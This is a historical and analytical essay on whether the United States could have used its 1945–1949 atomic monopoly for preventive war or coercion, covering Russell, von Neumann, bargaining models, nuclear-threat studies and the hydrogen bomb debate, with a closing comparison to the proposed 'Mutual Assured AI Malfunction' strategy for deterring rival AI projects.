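The American Defense Department defines a preventive war as one begun in the belief that a conflict is inevitable, though not imminent, and that delay would be riskier. It defines a pre-emptive attack as one begun on clear evidence that the enemy is about to strike. Blitz quotes both definitions in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* and adds an older test from international law. In the 1840s Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, told the British that striking first was justified only if the danger was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The Soviet Union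 had no atomic bomb until August 1949, so an American attack to stop it from getting one could not have met that test.

The United States could have used its monopoly against the Soviet Union in three ways. It could have attacked at once, threatened to attack unless the Soviet government accepted international control, or bombed only the Soviet atomic plants. Later writers often treat these options as one, although they carried different risks and had different supporters.

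### Attacking without conditions

The best-known call for an immediate attack came from John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the plutonium bomb and helped found game theory. He believed that war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and would be far worse once both sides had bombs. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he reportedly said. Blitz traces the remark through two books to an article in Life magazine on von Neumann's death, so it is a secondhand report of conversation, not a plan he put to the government. Blitz points out that nothing the Soviet government did could have satisfied him.

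Some officers held similar views. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) found that the idea became widespread after the war, though its supporters often spoke cryptically because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had helped run the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, wrote more directly in a classified memorandum. He strongly advocated a preventive war with atomic bombs and hinted that he would also use biological weapons if there was evidence that the Soviets meant to.

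The officers drew on the theory of strategic bombing. Nobody could stop every bomber, they reasoned, so the surest way to protect American cities was to destroy the enemy's aircraft and factories first. To make this acceptable, some of them proposed a new definition of aggression. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of the official American report on the bombing of Japan, wrote that an enemy committed an act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. Under this definition, destroying that force before it could attack would count as defence.

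The board that evaluated the Bikini tests, led by MIT president Karl Compton, made a related argument in its final report of December 1947. It concluded that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed the relevant paragraphs when they sent the report to the White House, and left the decision to the president. Forrestal's covering letter described a law that would make it the president's duty, after consulting his cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Retaliation normally comes after an attack, and Gentile thinks Forrestal chose the word as a hedge.

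Truman rejected the idea. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs.

The number of officers who wanted a preventive war depends on how broadly the term is defined. Ofstie clearly wanted one. Compton's board wanted the United States to be ready to hit an enemy before it did serious damage, which might mean days or years before an attack. Other officers expected the Soviets to strike first without warning, and used this to argue for a large bomber force. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, goes further than Gentile and attributes a policy of unconditional preventive war to the Defense Department from 1946 to 1950, citing war plans such as Broiler and Trojan. But the planners expected the war to begin with a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, so their plans to bomb Moscow were not proposals to start a war.

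The most public advocacy came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, told an audience at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, removed him from his post. Bernard Brodie, a leading civilian strategist, wrote to Anderson that the affair had publicized his view more forcefully than anything else could have. The Soviet Union had by then tested its own bomb, so Matthews and Anderson were proposing a more dangerous war than the one von Neumann had in mind.

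### Russell's ultimatum

People still find Bertrand Russell's position surprising because he was known for opposing the First World War. But he was never against all wars, and he had supported the war against Hitler. He wanted a world government with a monopoly of modern weapons, and after 1945 he saw the Soviet government as the main obstacle.

Perkins distinguishes an ultimatum that its author expects the other side to accept from one that its author expects the other side to refuse. The table applies this distinction to Russell's statements.

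| Date | Where | What Russell proposed | Did he expect the Soviets to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1945 | Private letter to Gamel Brenan | Nothing. He described an American war of conquest as the one thing that could save the world, and said he would not dream of advocating it | Does not apply |
| 20 October 1945 | *Cavalcade*, a magazine | A confederation led by the United States, with war justified if the Soviets would not join after time to think | He did not say, though he was fairly hopeful elsewhere that autumn |
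| 3 December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | An alliance that would tell the Soviets to join it or face war | He was inclined to think so |
| 6 March 1948 | *The New Leader*, a magazine | The same threat | He gave no opinion |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille, an American | The same threat | No |
| 1 June 1948 | *Dagens Nyheter*, a Swedish newspaper | An invitation to join, and stronger defences in Western Europe | He thought refusal "all too likely" |
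| 20 November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School, London | A stronger Western alliance | He hoped they would see that they could not win a war |

Russell became gloomier in 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan. In the Marseille letter, the harshest of the documents, he wrote that communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. The Westminster talk caused more trouble at the time. Asked about Britain's chances in another war, Russell said that if Soviet policy did not change, the possibilities were war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He thought the choice was clear. Newspapers reported that he had called for an atomic attack, and he denied it.

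Russell later gave conflicting accounts. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter in 1954. In 1959 Russell told a BBC interviewer that the charge was "entirely true", that he did not repent of it, and that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". In his autobiography he explained the denials as a failure of memory. Perkins does not fully believe this, because Russell's 1953 denial cited a 1951 letter in which he had openly admitted hoping that threats would make the Soviets accept the Baruch Plan. Perkins suggests that Russell had forgotten the Marseille letter, and later blurred the record to draw attention away from it.

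Blitz thinks Russell never publicly advocated preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, and von Neumann to a prosecutor who asks the court to impose it. Perkins agrees on the substance and does not mind if people call Russell's policy preventive war, as long as they understand the condition. The philosopher Douglas Lackey thought the condition meant little, since the Soviets would have had to give up their sovereignty to meet it. Perkins replies that Russell asked them to give up only the right to arm and make war, and would have let them keep socialism.

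Lackey's objection is stronger from Moscow's point of view. Stalin had refused inspection by a body he thought the Americans would control, and an ultimatum would have demanded much more. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing Soviet expansion, warned in 1947 that public threats could keep the Soviet government from yielding, even when yielding was sensible, because its prestige would be at stake. Blitz faults Russell for never addressing this argument. If Kennan was right, Russell's threat would probably have left the United States to choose between starting the war and backing down.

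Russell's *Cavalcade* article also included a milder plan that few people noticed. The United States would keep its bombs for the time being and protect any country that joined an alliance and agreed not to make bombs. He thought this would be less effective than a world government but far less harmful than another war. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 created a similar alliance, although Britain still built its own bomb.

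### Bombing only the atomic plants

An attack on the Soviet atomic plants alone would have killed far fewer people than an attack on cities. It would also have matched the stated aim of stopping the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

In the 1940s the United States could not have raided the Soviet atomic plants, because its planners knew too little about them to target them. The government would also have had to expect a raid to start a wider war, since its planners assumed that any conflict with the Soviet Union would be total. George Lincoln, who led the Joint Chiefs' strategic planners, called such a war "the equivalent of an Armageddon" (quoted in Gentile's article). If the Soviet army had responded to a raid by marching west, the United States would have been fighting a full war against a country with most of its industry intact.

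A preventive attack became more practical once aircraft and satellites could photograph the target. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). It held back again, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that understand their relative strength should usually be able to reach a settlement that both prefer to fighting. A large shift in power can prevent this. The country losing its advantage would accept a promise that its rival will not exploit its future strength, but the rival cannot bind itself to keep even a sincere promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

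A small model shows when it leads to war. Two countries are in a dispute over something with a total value of 1. A fraction δ of that value lies in the future, after the rival has the bomb, and 1 − δ lies in the present. The leader's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂ later, and a war costs it c. If it fights now, it can expect p₁ − c. If it waits, the most the rival can give it today is everything in dispute at present, worth 1 − δ. Later the rival need only offer enough to make fighting unattractive, which is p₂ − c on the part that remains. The leader does better by fighting now if

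p₁ − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p₂ − c).

Suppose that nine-tenths of the value lies in the future (δ = 0.9), that war reduces the leader's payoff by 0.1, and that the leader's chance of winning will fall from 80 per cent to 50 per cent. Fighting now is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.46, so the leader fights, even though the rival has offered everything it can. If the other numbers stay the same, the leader does better by fighting whenever its present chance of winning is above 56 per cent.

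If the leader's chance of winning falls only from 80 to 78 per cent, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.68 = 0.712, slightly more than fighting now. A rival's growth has to be large and fairly sudden to cause a war in this way, because the rival can compensate the leader for a small loss.

Oddly, the leader in the first example would still fight if war cost 0.4 instead of 0.1, because fighting would be worth 0.4 and waiting only 0.19. This happens because the model assumes that the rival will use its new strength to push the leader down to the least it would accept, and a leader for whom war is more costly will accept less. Suppose instead that the two countries later divided the value in line with their chances in a war, so that the leader kept half. Waiting would then be worth 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, and the leader would fight only if war cost less than 0.25. The case for a preventive war therefore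 depends heavily on what the leader expects the rival to demand once it is strong.

### Applying the model to 1946–1949

The model seems to fit the American monopoly well. The United States had a weapon that the Soviet Union lacked and was certain to build, and the Soviet Union could not credibly promise to stop. International control was an attempt to solve this commitment problem. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would not have relied on a Soviet promise, because the Soviet Union would not have had the plants it needed to build a bomb.

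The numbers fit less well. In 1946 the United States had too few bombs for the monopoly to add much to its chance of winning, so p₁ was not much higher than p₂. By the middle of 1949 it had many more, but the Soviet test that August did not immediately reduce its chance by much. The advantage declined over years, so 1949 looks more like the example in which the leader's chance falls by two points.

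American officials also misjudged when the Soviets would get the bomb. In a world like the model's, the best time for a preventive war is just before the rival gets its bomb, since the leader's stockpile grows until then. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. Even an administration that wanted a preventive war could reasonably have put it off for three more years, and would have missed its chance.

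The model also wrongly assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. The *Harmon Report* did not expect the planned bombing to do that. To keep the Soviet Union from building a bomb after such a war, the United States would have had to conquer and occupy the country, or bomb it again whenever it rebuilt its plants. Either would have made the cost c much larger than that of a few weeks of bombing.

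### Why the United States held back

Military weakness is enough to explain why the United States did not attack in 1946 or 1947, but not why the government let itself stay weak. An administration that meant to use the monopoly before it ended would have bought more bombers in 1945. Truman instead kept the military budget low, left the bombs in civilian hands and gave his planners no sign that he wanted a war.

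In early 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that American pre-eminence in atomic energy "will wane with the passage of time". They estimated that a determined great power could build the bomb in five to seven years if other countries helped with special equipment, and in fifteen to twenty without that help. Unlike von Neumann, they concluded that the United States should take the lead in negotiating controls before anyone else had bombs. They thought a surprise atomic attack would suit a dictatorship better than a democracy, so Americans had the most to gain from a ban.

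The danger to Western Europe was another restraint. American planners expected to lose much of the region at the start of any war, and its people knew this. A newspaper report of October 1947, *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, describes a lecture by Russell in Amsterdam. He said that if war came after the Soviets had a stock of bombs, Soviet troops would occupy the western part of the continent and American troops would occupy Britain, with the Americans bombing the continent and the Soviets bombing Britain. Russell meant this as a reason to act before the Soviets had the bomb. But an early war would also have brought the Soviet army west, and American bombers would then have had to attack it on the soil of America's allies.

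The belief that time was on the American side mattered too. Kennan argued that Soviet leaders thought communism would win in the end and so felt no need to hurry, which made patience a reasonable policy. Even Russell, in his Westminster talk, called the eventual fall of the Soviet dictatorship certain. In November 1948 the National Security Council concluded in NSC 20/4, which Battle describes, that the Soviet Union was not actively seeking a war and that one would probably begin through a miscalculation. The council expected the Soviets to match Western atomic, biological and chemical weapons by 1955, but it did not think war was inevitable, and preventive war makes little sense without that belief.

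The government gave its fullest answer in NSC-68, a paper of April 1950 better known for recommending a large rearmament programme. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. NSC-68 considers war in the near future as one of several courses open to the United States, and Blitz quotes its reasons for rejecting that course.

Most of these reasons concern what would happen after an American victory. The drafters thought that the American people would probably rally behind a war once it began, but that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many Americans would doubt that the war was just or that their government had tried everything else. Even more people abroad would share these doubts, especially in Western Europe, which the Soviets would have occupied and where they would have killed their most outspoken opponents. The United States would then find it hard to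 build a satisfactory order among nations. The contest with communism was partly about ideas, and the drafters thought that winning such a war would bring the United States little closer to winning that part of the contest.

This answer is more practical than it may look, because it treats the support of other countries as something the United States needed and would lose. The drafters did not claim that the public would have prevented a war, and they may have been right that it would not. But public opinion did limit what people could say. Anderson was dismissed, and in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted to condemn Russell's "recent statements" on preventive war as incompatible with his being its president. Bone gives the vote as 28 to 8, at a meeting attended by 50 of the club's 422 members, so it shows little beyond the feelings of active members.

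### Whether restraint was a mistake

Some people have since argued that von Neumann was right. They say the United States could have prevented the Soviet arsenal but instead accepted decades in which a mistake could have killed hundreds of millions of people. The fact that no nuclear war happened does not settle the matter, because a reckless choice can still turn out well.

The argument depends on how likely and how deadly a later war would have been. If a war in the late 1940s would have killed 20 million people and a later war with large arsenals on both sides would have killed 400 million, the early war would have killed fewer people on average as long as the chance of the later one was more than 5 per cent. Both death tolls are invented, but the first is not excessive, since the Harmon committee expected close to 3 million deaths from the first month of bombing alone. A yearly risk of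 1 per cent, which the long peace does not rule out, would have added up to more than 5 per cent within six years.

The calculation assumes that an early war would have removed the later danger. If it had only halved the danger, the chance of a later war would need to be above 10 per cent. An early war might not have done even that, because the physics was public, Britain was working on a bomb, and a defeated Soviet Union would have had strong reasons to try again to build one. The United States would have had to police the world's uranium by force, with few willing allies, for as long as it wanted to keep its monopoly.

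The advocates' record as forecasters is another reason to distrust the calculations. In a 1948 article, Russell listed six possible futures. He preferred one in which the two sides divided the world and left each other alone, but he thought it unlikely, and he considered it highly improbable that Russia would return to capitalism. "I expect a war," he concluded. As Blitz points out, the two sides did coexist, and the Soviet system then collapsed. Perkins also thinks Russell underestimated the chance of peaceful coexistence. One outcome doesn't prove that the odds were good, but it does show how easily an intelligent person who is convinced that war is coming can rule out the other possibilities. A preventive war would have turned the deaths Russell was only predicting into certain ones.

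The other side can also use any rule that allows a preventive war. Anderson wrote that building a force that might one day destroy the United States was an act of war. By that rule, the American bomber fleet was an act of war against the Soviet Union, and Stalin would have been entitled to attack it.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to face the same temptation over AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think a state with sole possession of superintelligence could subdue its rivals, perhaps by finding their nuclear submarines or building a defence against their missiles, and would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

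States could sabotage a rival's AI project in several ways, from secretly interfering with training runs and launching cyberattacks to bombing data centres. Each leading state knows the others could do this, so none should dare to bid openly for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and make those data centres more transparent to rival states.

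*Superintelligence Strategy* cites Russell as a staunch pacifist who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. He was not a strict pacifist, and his public proposal was an ultimatum. The paper's own proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is also an ultimatum, with sabotage in place of war. A country relying on mutual assured destruction threatens to answer an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone, to stop the rival from acquiring a capability. In this respect MAIM is closer to the arguments of 1946 than to the later nuclear standoff.

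The commitment problem would be much more severe than it was in the 1940s if superintelligence did what Hendrycks and colleagues fear. If a state's chance of winning a war fell to zero once its rival had superintelligence, and the other numbers in the model stayed the same, the state could expect nothing from the future, so waiting would be worth at most 0.1. It would fight now if its chance of winning was above 20 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in the earlier example. Sabotage that did not lead to war would do the state less harm than fighting, and would therefore be more tempting.

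MAIM has some advantages over the plans of the 1940s. Both sides can threaten sabotage, so it does not depend on one country's good intentions. Large data centres are also easier to find than Soviet reactors were in 1949, and they can be sabotaged without killing anybody.

The weak point of preventive sabotage is knowing when to act. A state would have to judge whether a project was close to giving a rival dominance, when even a company's own researchers may disagree about what a model will be able to do. The CIA misjudged when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb, and a similar error might lead a state to sabotage a harmless project or leave a dangerous one alone. The rival could also hide its most important work among ordinary computing. Transparency would help, but it would bring back the trade-off with security that contributed to the failure of inspection proposals in 1946.

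Sabotage might not achieve much, either. A damaged data centre can be repaired, and a copy of the model's weights may survive elsewhere. Like a raid on the Soviet atomic plants, sabotage would only delay the programme unless the attacker was ready to repeat it. The target might also treat the bombing of a data centre as the start of a war, and the states most likely to be building superintelligence have nuclear weapons. The threat of sabotage will not deter a government that doubts its rival would run that risk, and a government that believes the threat may work faster and in greater secrecy rather than stop.

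Under MAIM, rivals would have as much reason to sabotage a defensive lead in aligned AI as an aggressive one, unless the leader could show them that its lead was defensive.

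## Using the monopoly in diplomacy, and responding when it ended

Truman would not start a war to exploit the monopoly, but some of his officials expected it to help them in negotiations. A threat can work as deterrence, by stopping a rival from doing something such as invading Western Europe, or as compellence, by making a rival do something such as withdraw its troops. The bomb did little to help the United States compel the Soviet Union in these four years. It may have done more to deter a Soviet attack, but that is hard to prove because nobody knows whether Stalin would have attacked without it.

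### London, September 1945

The foreign ministers of the five main Allied powers met in London on 11 September 1945 to start work on peace treaties with Germany's former allies. Byrnes wanted the Soviets to let more non-communists into the governments of Romania and Bulgaria, which the Soviet army occupied. A week earlier, Stimson had written in his diary that Byrnes was counting on having the bomb in his pocket to get through the conference. On the day it opened, Stimson sent Truman his warning against negotiating that way.

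Molotov refused to be impressed. At a reception he jokingly asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes joked back that unless Molotov stopped stalling, "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket", and Molotov is said to have laughed. Battle nevertheless treats the reply as a sign of a "wild west" mentality in the administration.

The conference ended on 2 October without agreement. Molotov had conceded nothing on Romania or Bulgaria and had asked for a share in controlling occupied Japan. In December Byrnes went to Moscow and settled for small changes to the two governments. At a Kremlin dinner there, Molotov joked that James Conant, who was in the American delegation, might have a piece of the bomb in his waistcoat pocket. Stalin cut him off, saying that the subject was too serious for jokes, and drank to the American scientists.

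Byrnes had never said what the United States would do if Molotov refused, and a threat of atomic attack over the membership of a Bulgarian cabinet would not have been believable. The bomb may even have made Molotov more stubborn. David Holloway argues that Stalin thought any sign of fear would invite more pressure and therefore told his diplomats to stand firm. In Holloway's view, the monopoly made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but less willing to compromise.

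### Iran, 1946

British and Soviet troops had occupied Iran during the war and were due to leave by 2 March 1946. On that day, according to RFE/RL, Moscow announced only a partial withdrawal. Stalin told the Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, that Soviet "honor" was involved in the question of autonomy for Azerbaijan, the northern province where the Soviets were backing a separatist government. Iran took its complaint to the Security Council with American support. On 24 March the Soviet government promised to leave within six weeks, and its troops were gone in May.

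Six years later Truman told reporters that he had forced the Soviet troops out with an ultimatum to Stalin. According to the anonymous article *Did Truman threaten a nuclear strike if the Soviet Union didn't withdraw* (2018), a White House spokesman issued a correction the same day, saying that the president had used "ultimatum" in a "non-technical layman sense" and meant American leadership at the United Nations and ordinary diplomacy.

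Senator Henry Jackson later told a more dramatic version of the story in Time's *Good Old Days*. He said he had heard from Truman that the president had summoned Gromyko and given the Soviets 48 hours to leave Iran, or he would drop the bomb on them. Jackson added that "they moved in 24 hours," but they actually took weeks. Thorpe (1978), in *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis*, points out that Truman made no such claim before 1952, and concludes that he created a myth which scholars then kept alive.

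Stalin had other reasons to withdraw from Iran. Qavam had offered him a joint oil company, subject to approval by the Iranian parliament, which rejected it in 1947, long after the Soviet troops had left. In a May 1946 letter to the separatist leader Ja'afar Pishevari, Stalin explained that keeping troops in Iran would have undercut Soviet demands for the British and Americans to leave other countries. He may also have had the bomb in mind, but nobody has found evidence that he was threatened.

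### Berlin, 1948

The Soviet blockade of Berlin was itself an attempt at compellence. Stalin wanted the Western powers to drop their plans for a separate West German state or give up the city. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, proposed sending an armed convoy to Berlin by road. Truman chose to supply the city by air instead.

In July he also sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. The B-29 was widely known as the aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, and newspapers assumed that these could carry atomic bombs, but they could not. The only bombers modified to carry them belonged to a group that stayed in New Mexico, and the bombs stayed in the United States under civilian custody. The American government let people draw the wrong conclusion, which took little effort and did not commit it to anything.

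The bombers' effect is hard to judge. Stalin kept up the blockade for about ten months after they arrived, so they did not compel him to lift it. The airlift's success and a Western embargo on trade with the Soviet zone better explain why he eventually did. But his forces never shot down the transport aircraft, though they easily could have, and one likely reason is fear of war with a country that had atomic bombs. He may have known that the bombers were a bluff, since Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy in the British embassy in Washington, handled atomic matters there.

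The crisis had a more lasting effect on the Americans. According to Battle, the war plan Halfmoon assumed full cooperation with British and Canadian forces. American bombers kept using the British airfields after the blockade ended.

### Cover for a small army

The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later. Voters wanted soldiers home and taxes down, and the bomb made both seem safe. Truman's budget ceiling of 1948 fell well short of the $23.6 billion that the services thought they needed just to maintain the forces they had. Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, argued that only the fear of atomic retaliation by his bombers could keep the Soviets from attacking. Congress partly agreed, and by April it had paid for 58 air groups instead of 48, although the Air Force wanted 70.

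On 4 April 1949 the United States and eleven other countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty, in which each agreed to treat an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. The American occupation troops in Germany were far too few to stop a Soviet invasion, so the American promise depended on the bombers. But the Harmon committee was about to report that bombing would not seriously hamper a Soviet advance. Days before the signing, Churchill had told an audience in Boston that only the American bomb had kept Europe from becoming communist.

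The arrangement was cheap, and it gave Western Europeans some confidence while they rebuilt their economies. The North Atlantic Treaty took effect on 24 August 1949. Five days later the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending the monopoly on which the arrangement relied.

### What the studies of threats found

Political scientists have collected larger numbers of cases because a few episodes cannot settle whether atomic weapons help a country get its way. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools of compellence, the use of threats to force concessions. They explain why more fully in *Standoffs*, a chapter of a later book. States usually make such threats to obtain something, often territory, which a nuclear weapon can destroy but not seize. Using one would also do heavy diplomatic and economic damage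 to the state that used it. A state might accept that damage to defend its own existence, but a state making demands rarely has its existence at stake.

They tested this on 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, each a demand to change the status quo backed by a threat of force. Some threats involved several states, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. A threat succeeded if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. The adjusted figures in the table come from a statistical model that accounts for the balance of conventional forces, the stakes, past conflicts and shows of force.

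| Measure | Nuclear-armed challengers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Threats that succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
| Adjusted chance of success | 29% | 41% |
| Adjusted chance of success against a target without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Crises in which the challenger made a show of force | 78% | 74% |

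Nuclear-armed states did worse on every measure of success. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for other factors, however, they could not distinguish the nuclear challengers' success rate from that of other challengers, so they do not conclude that the weapons reduced the chance of success. The result held when they counted warheads, treated partial compliance as success, or left out the years before 1945.

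In the data behind the table, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded ten times in about 50 attempts, and those successes came from only seven crises. Even if every attempt were independent, 10 successes in 49 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 11 and 34 per cent. The data therefore give no support to the idea that nuclear threats work especially well, but the cases are too few to detect a modest benefit.

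A harder problem is that governments choose when to make threats. Weak countries that give way before anyone threatens them don't appear in the data, and the threats that do appear are the ones most likely to fail. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that most studies neglect this kind of selection and that both sides of the debate have therefore drawn unwarranted conclusions.

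Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear states took on harder disputes. If they had, more of their demands should have concerned territory or leadership, but only 51 per cent did, compared with 72 per cent for other states. They also used a model that jointly estimates the chance that a state makes a threat and the chance that the threat succeeds, and found no nuclear advantage. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on measuring how difficult a dispute is, and historians can seldom observe concessions that governments made quietly to avoid a quarrel.

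Most of the threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a discussion of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, the political scientist Dan Reiter notes that there have been only 19 overt nuclear threats. He compares the rest to a traffic officer directing cars, whose holstered gun probably makes no difference to the drivers.

### What the studies of nuclear superiority found

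*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013), published in the same journal issue, reached the opposite conclusion. In Kroenig's theory, each side in a crisis between nuclear powers tries to make the other back down by risking nuclear war, and the side with more weapons can run a larger risk because it would suffer less in that war. He studied 20 such crises, which produced 52 observations, and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, after allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and the ability to strike back after an attack. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimated that the superior side was more than ten times as likely as the inferior side to achieve its basic goals.

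In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (Duck of Minerva), Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that the superior and inferior sides had won at similar rates in Kroenig's 20 crises. Kroenig's different result seems to come partly from how he counted cases. A crisis with several participants produced several observations, and each pair of countries appeared twice, once from each side. He also counted Britain and France separately from the United States, their ally.

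Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reanalysed Kroenig's data in a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority*. One country's win rules out its opponent's, so Kroenig had grouped the two observations of each pair when he calculated the uncertainty of his estimate. But an error in the data produced 17 groups instead of 26. After correcting it, Higgins and colleagues found that the uncertainty was about 43 per cent larger than he had reported. With a further correction for small samples, the probability of seeing so strong a result if superiority had no effect rose from 0.3 per cent in the original to 7 per cent, above the usual limit of 5 per cent. The result also disappeared if they left out Britain and France, and in many cases if they left out a single crisis.

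Some of the cases were doubtful too. The data included a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union. Belgian paratroopers carried out the rescue in American aircraft and the Soviet government condemned it, but neither superpower demanded anything of the other.

Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and having weapons that could survive a first attack, though they warn against relying on so few cases. Their criticism shows that a few contestable decisions about 20 crises can change the answer, but not that superiority is useless.

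The two studies also measured different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted demands, most of them against countries without nuclear weapons, and asked whether the target complied before anyone used force. Kroenig counted crises between nuclear powers and asked who came out ahead, by whatever means. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sensibly suggests that nuclear crises do not all work in the same way, so it is unsurprising that the results depend on the choice of cases.

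### What the numbers say about a monopoly

We can learn little about 1945 to 1949 from either study. Kroenig's data exclude the period because he counts only crises between nuclear powers. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, a "monopoly" means only that the target had no nuclear weapons. The target might have had a nuclear-armed ally, and the challenger always knew that other countries had the bomb.

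Their lists of threats by nuclear-armed states contain no American threat before 1961. London, Iran and Berlin are missing because the United States did not make a clear demand backed by a threat of force in any of the three cases. The data therefore cannot show whether an atomic ultimatum of the kind Russell proposed would have worked, since nobody tried one.

Their reasoning is more useful here than their percentages. It fits the Bulgarian case, since atomic bombs could not have put non-communists into the government or kept them there. Other parts fit the period less well. Sechser and Fuhrmann expect a state that used nuclear weapons to face worldwide outrage, but in 1945 the United States had just used two, and most Americans approved. A leader with a real monopoly, a large arsenal and no strong custom against using it might make more believable threats than any state in their data. The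 United States was never in that position, because its arsenal was small for most of the monopoly.

### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the government turned its attention to getting ahead again. In October 1949 Truman approved a large expansion of the plants that made fissile material. Lewis Strauss wanted to go further, and urged his fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission to make "a quantum jump" and develop a hydrogen bomb.

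A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms. The fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and it needs temperatures that only a fission bomb could produce. Critical mass limits the size of a fission bomb, but a designer can keep adding fusion fuel. Scientists expected a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but in 1949 nobody knew how to make one work.

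The Commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee of scientists, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October, and all eight opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They opposed it even though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

The committee objected partly because tritium had to be made in reactors that could be making plutonium instead. Each spare neutron can make one atom of either, and a plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much, so making a kilogram of tritium would mean giving up about 80 kilograms of plutonium. That was enough for a dozen or more Nagasaki-type bombs, and nobody knew how much tritium the new weapon would need. The committee preferred to make more fissile material and to develop smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield.

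They also doubted that the weapon had a military purpose. Apart from the largest cities, very few targets were big enough to need it, and ordinary atomic bombs could already destroy those cities. If the Soviets built and used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could reply just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. They hoped to set an example that would put some limit on war. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb an evil thing in any light, but tied American restraint to an invitation for other countries to promise not to develop it. They argued that a serious violation would require a test, which the Air Force's filters could detect, and that American atomic bombs would be a sufficient answer to a country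 that cheated.

Fermi and Rabi's proposal avoided the problem that had blocked Baruch's and Gromyko's plans, because it needed no inspectors on Soviet soil and required neither government to give up a weapon it had. A country could still do research in secret, but it could hardly rely on a hydrogen bomb that it had never tested.

The Commission voted three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb, with Strauss in the minority. The bomb's supporters included the physicist Edward Teller, Senator McMahon and the Joint Chiefs, who thought it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon while the United States did not. They doubted that Stalin would hold back if the United States did. Acheson, by then Secretary of State, wondered how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

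Later evidence partly supports the advocates of the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists were already working on a fusion weapon in 1948. Andrei Sakharov, who led much of that work, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But Sakharov was writing about a unilateral halt, whereas Fermi and Rabi wanted to propose a mutual one, which nobody put to Moscow.

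### Truman's decision and NSC-68

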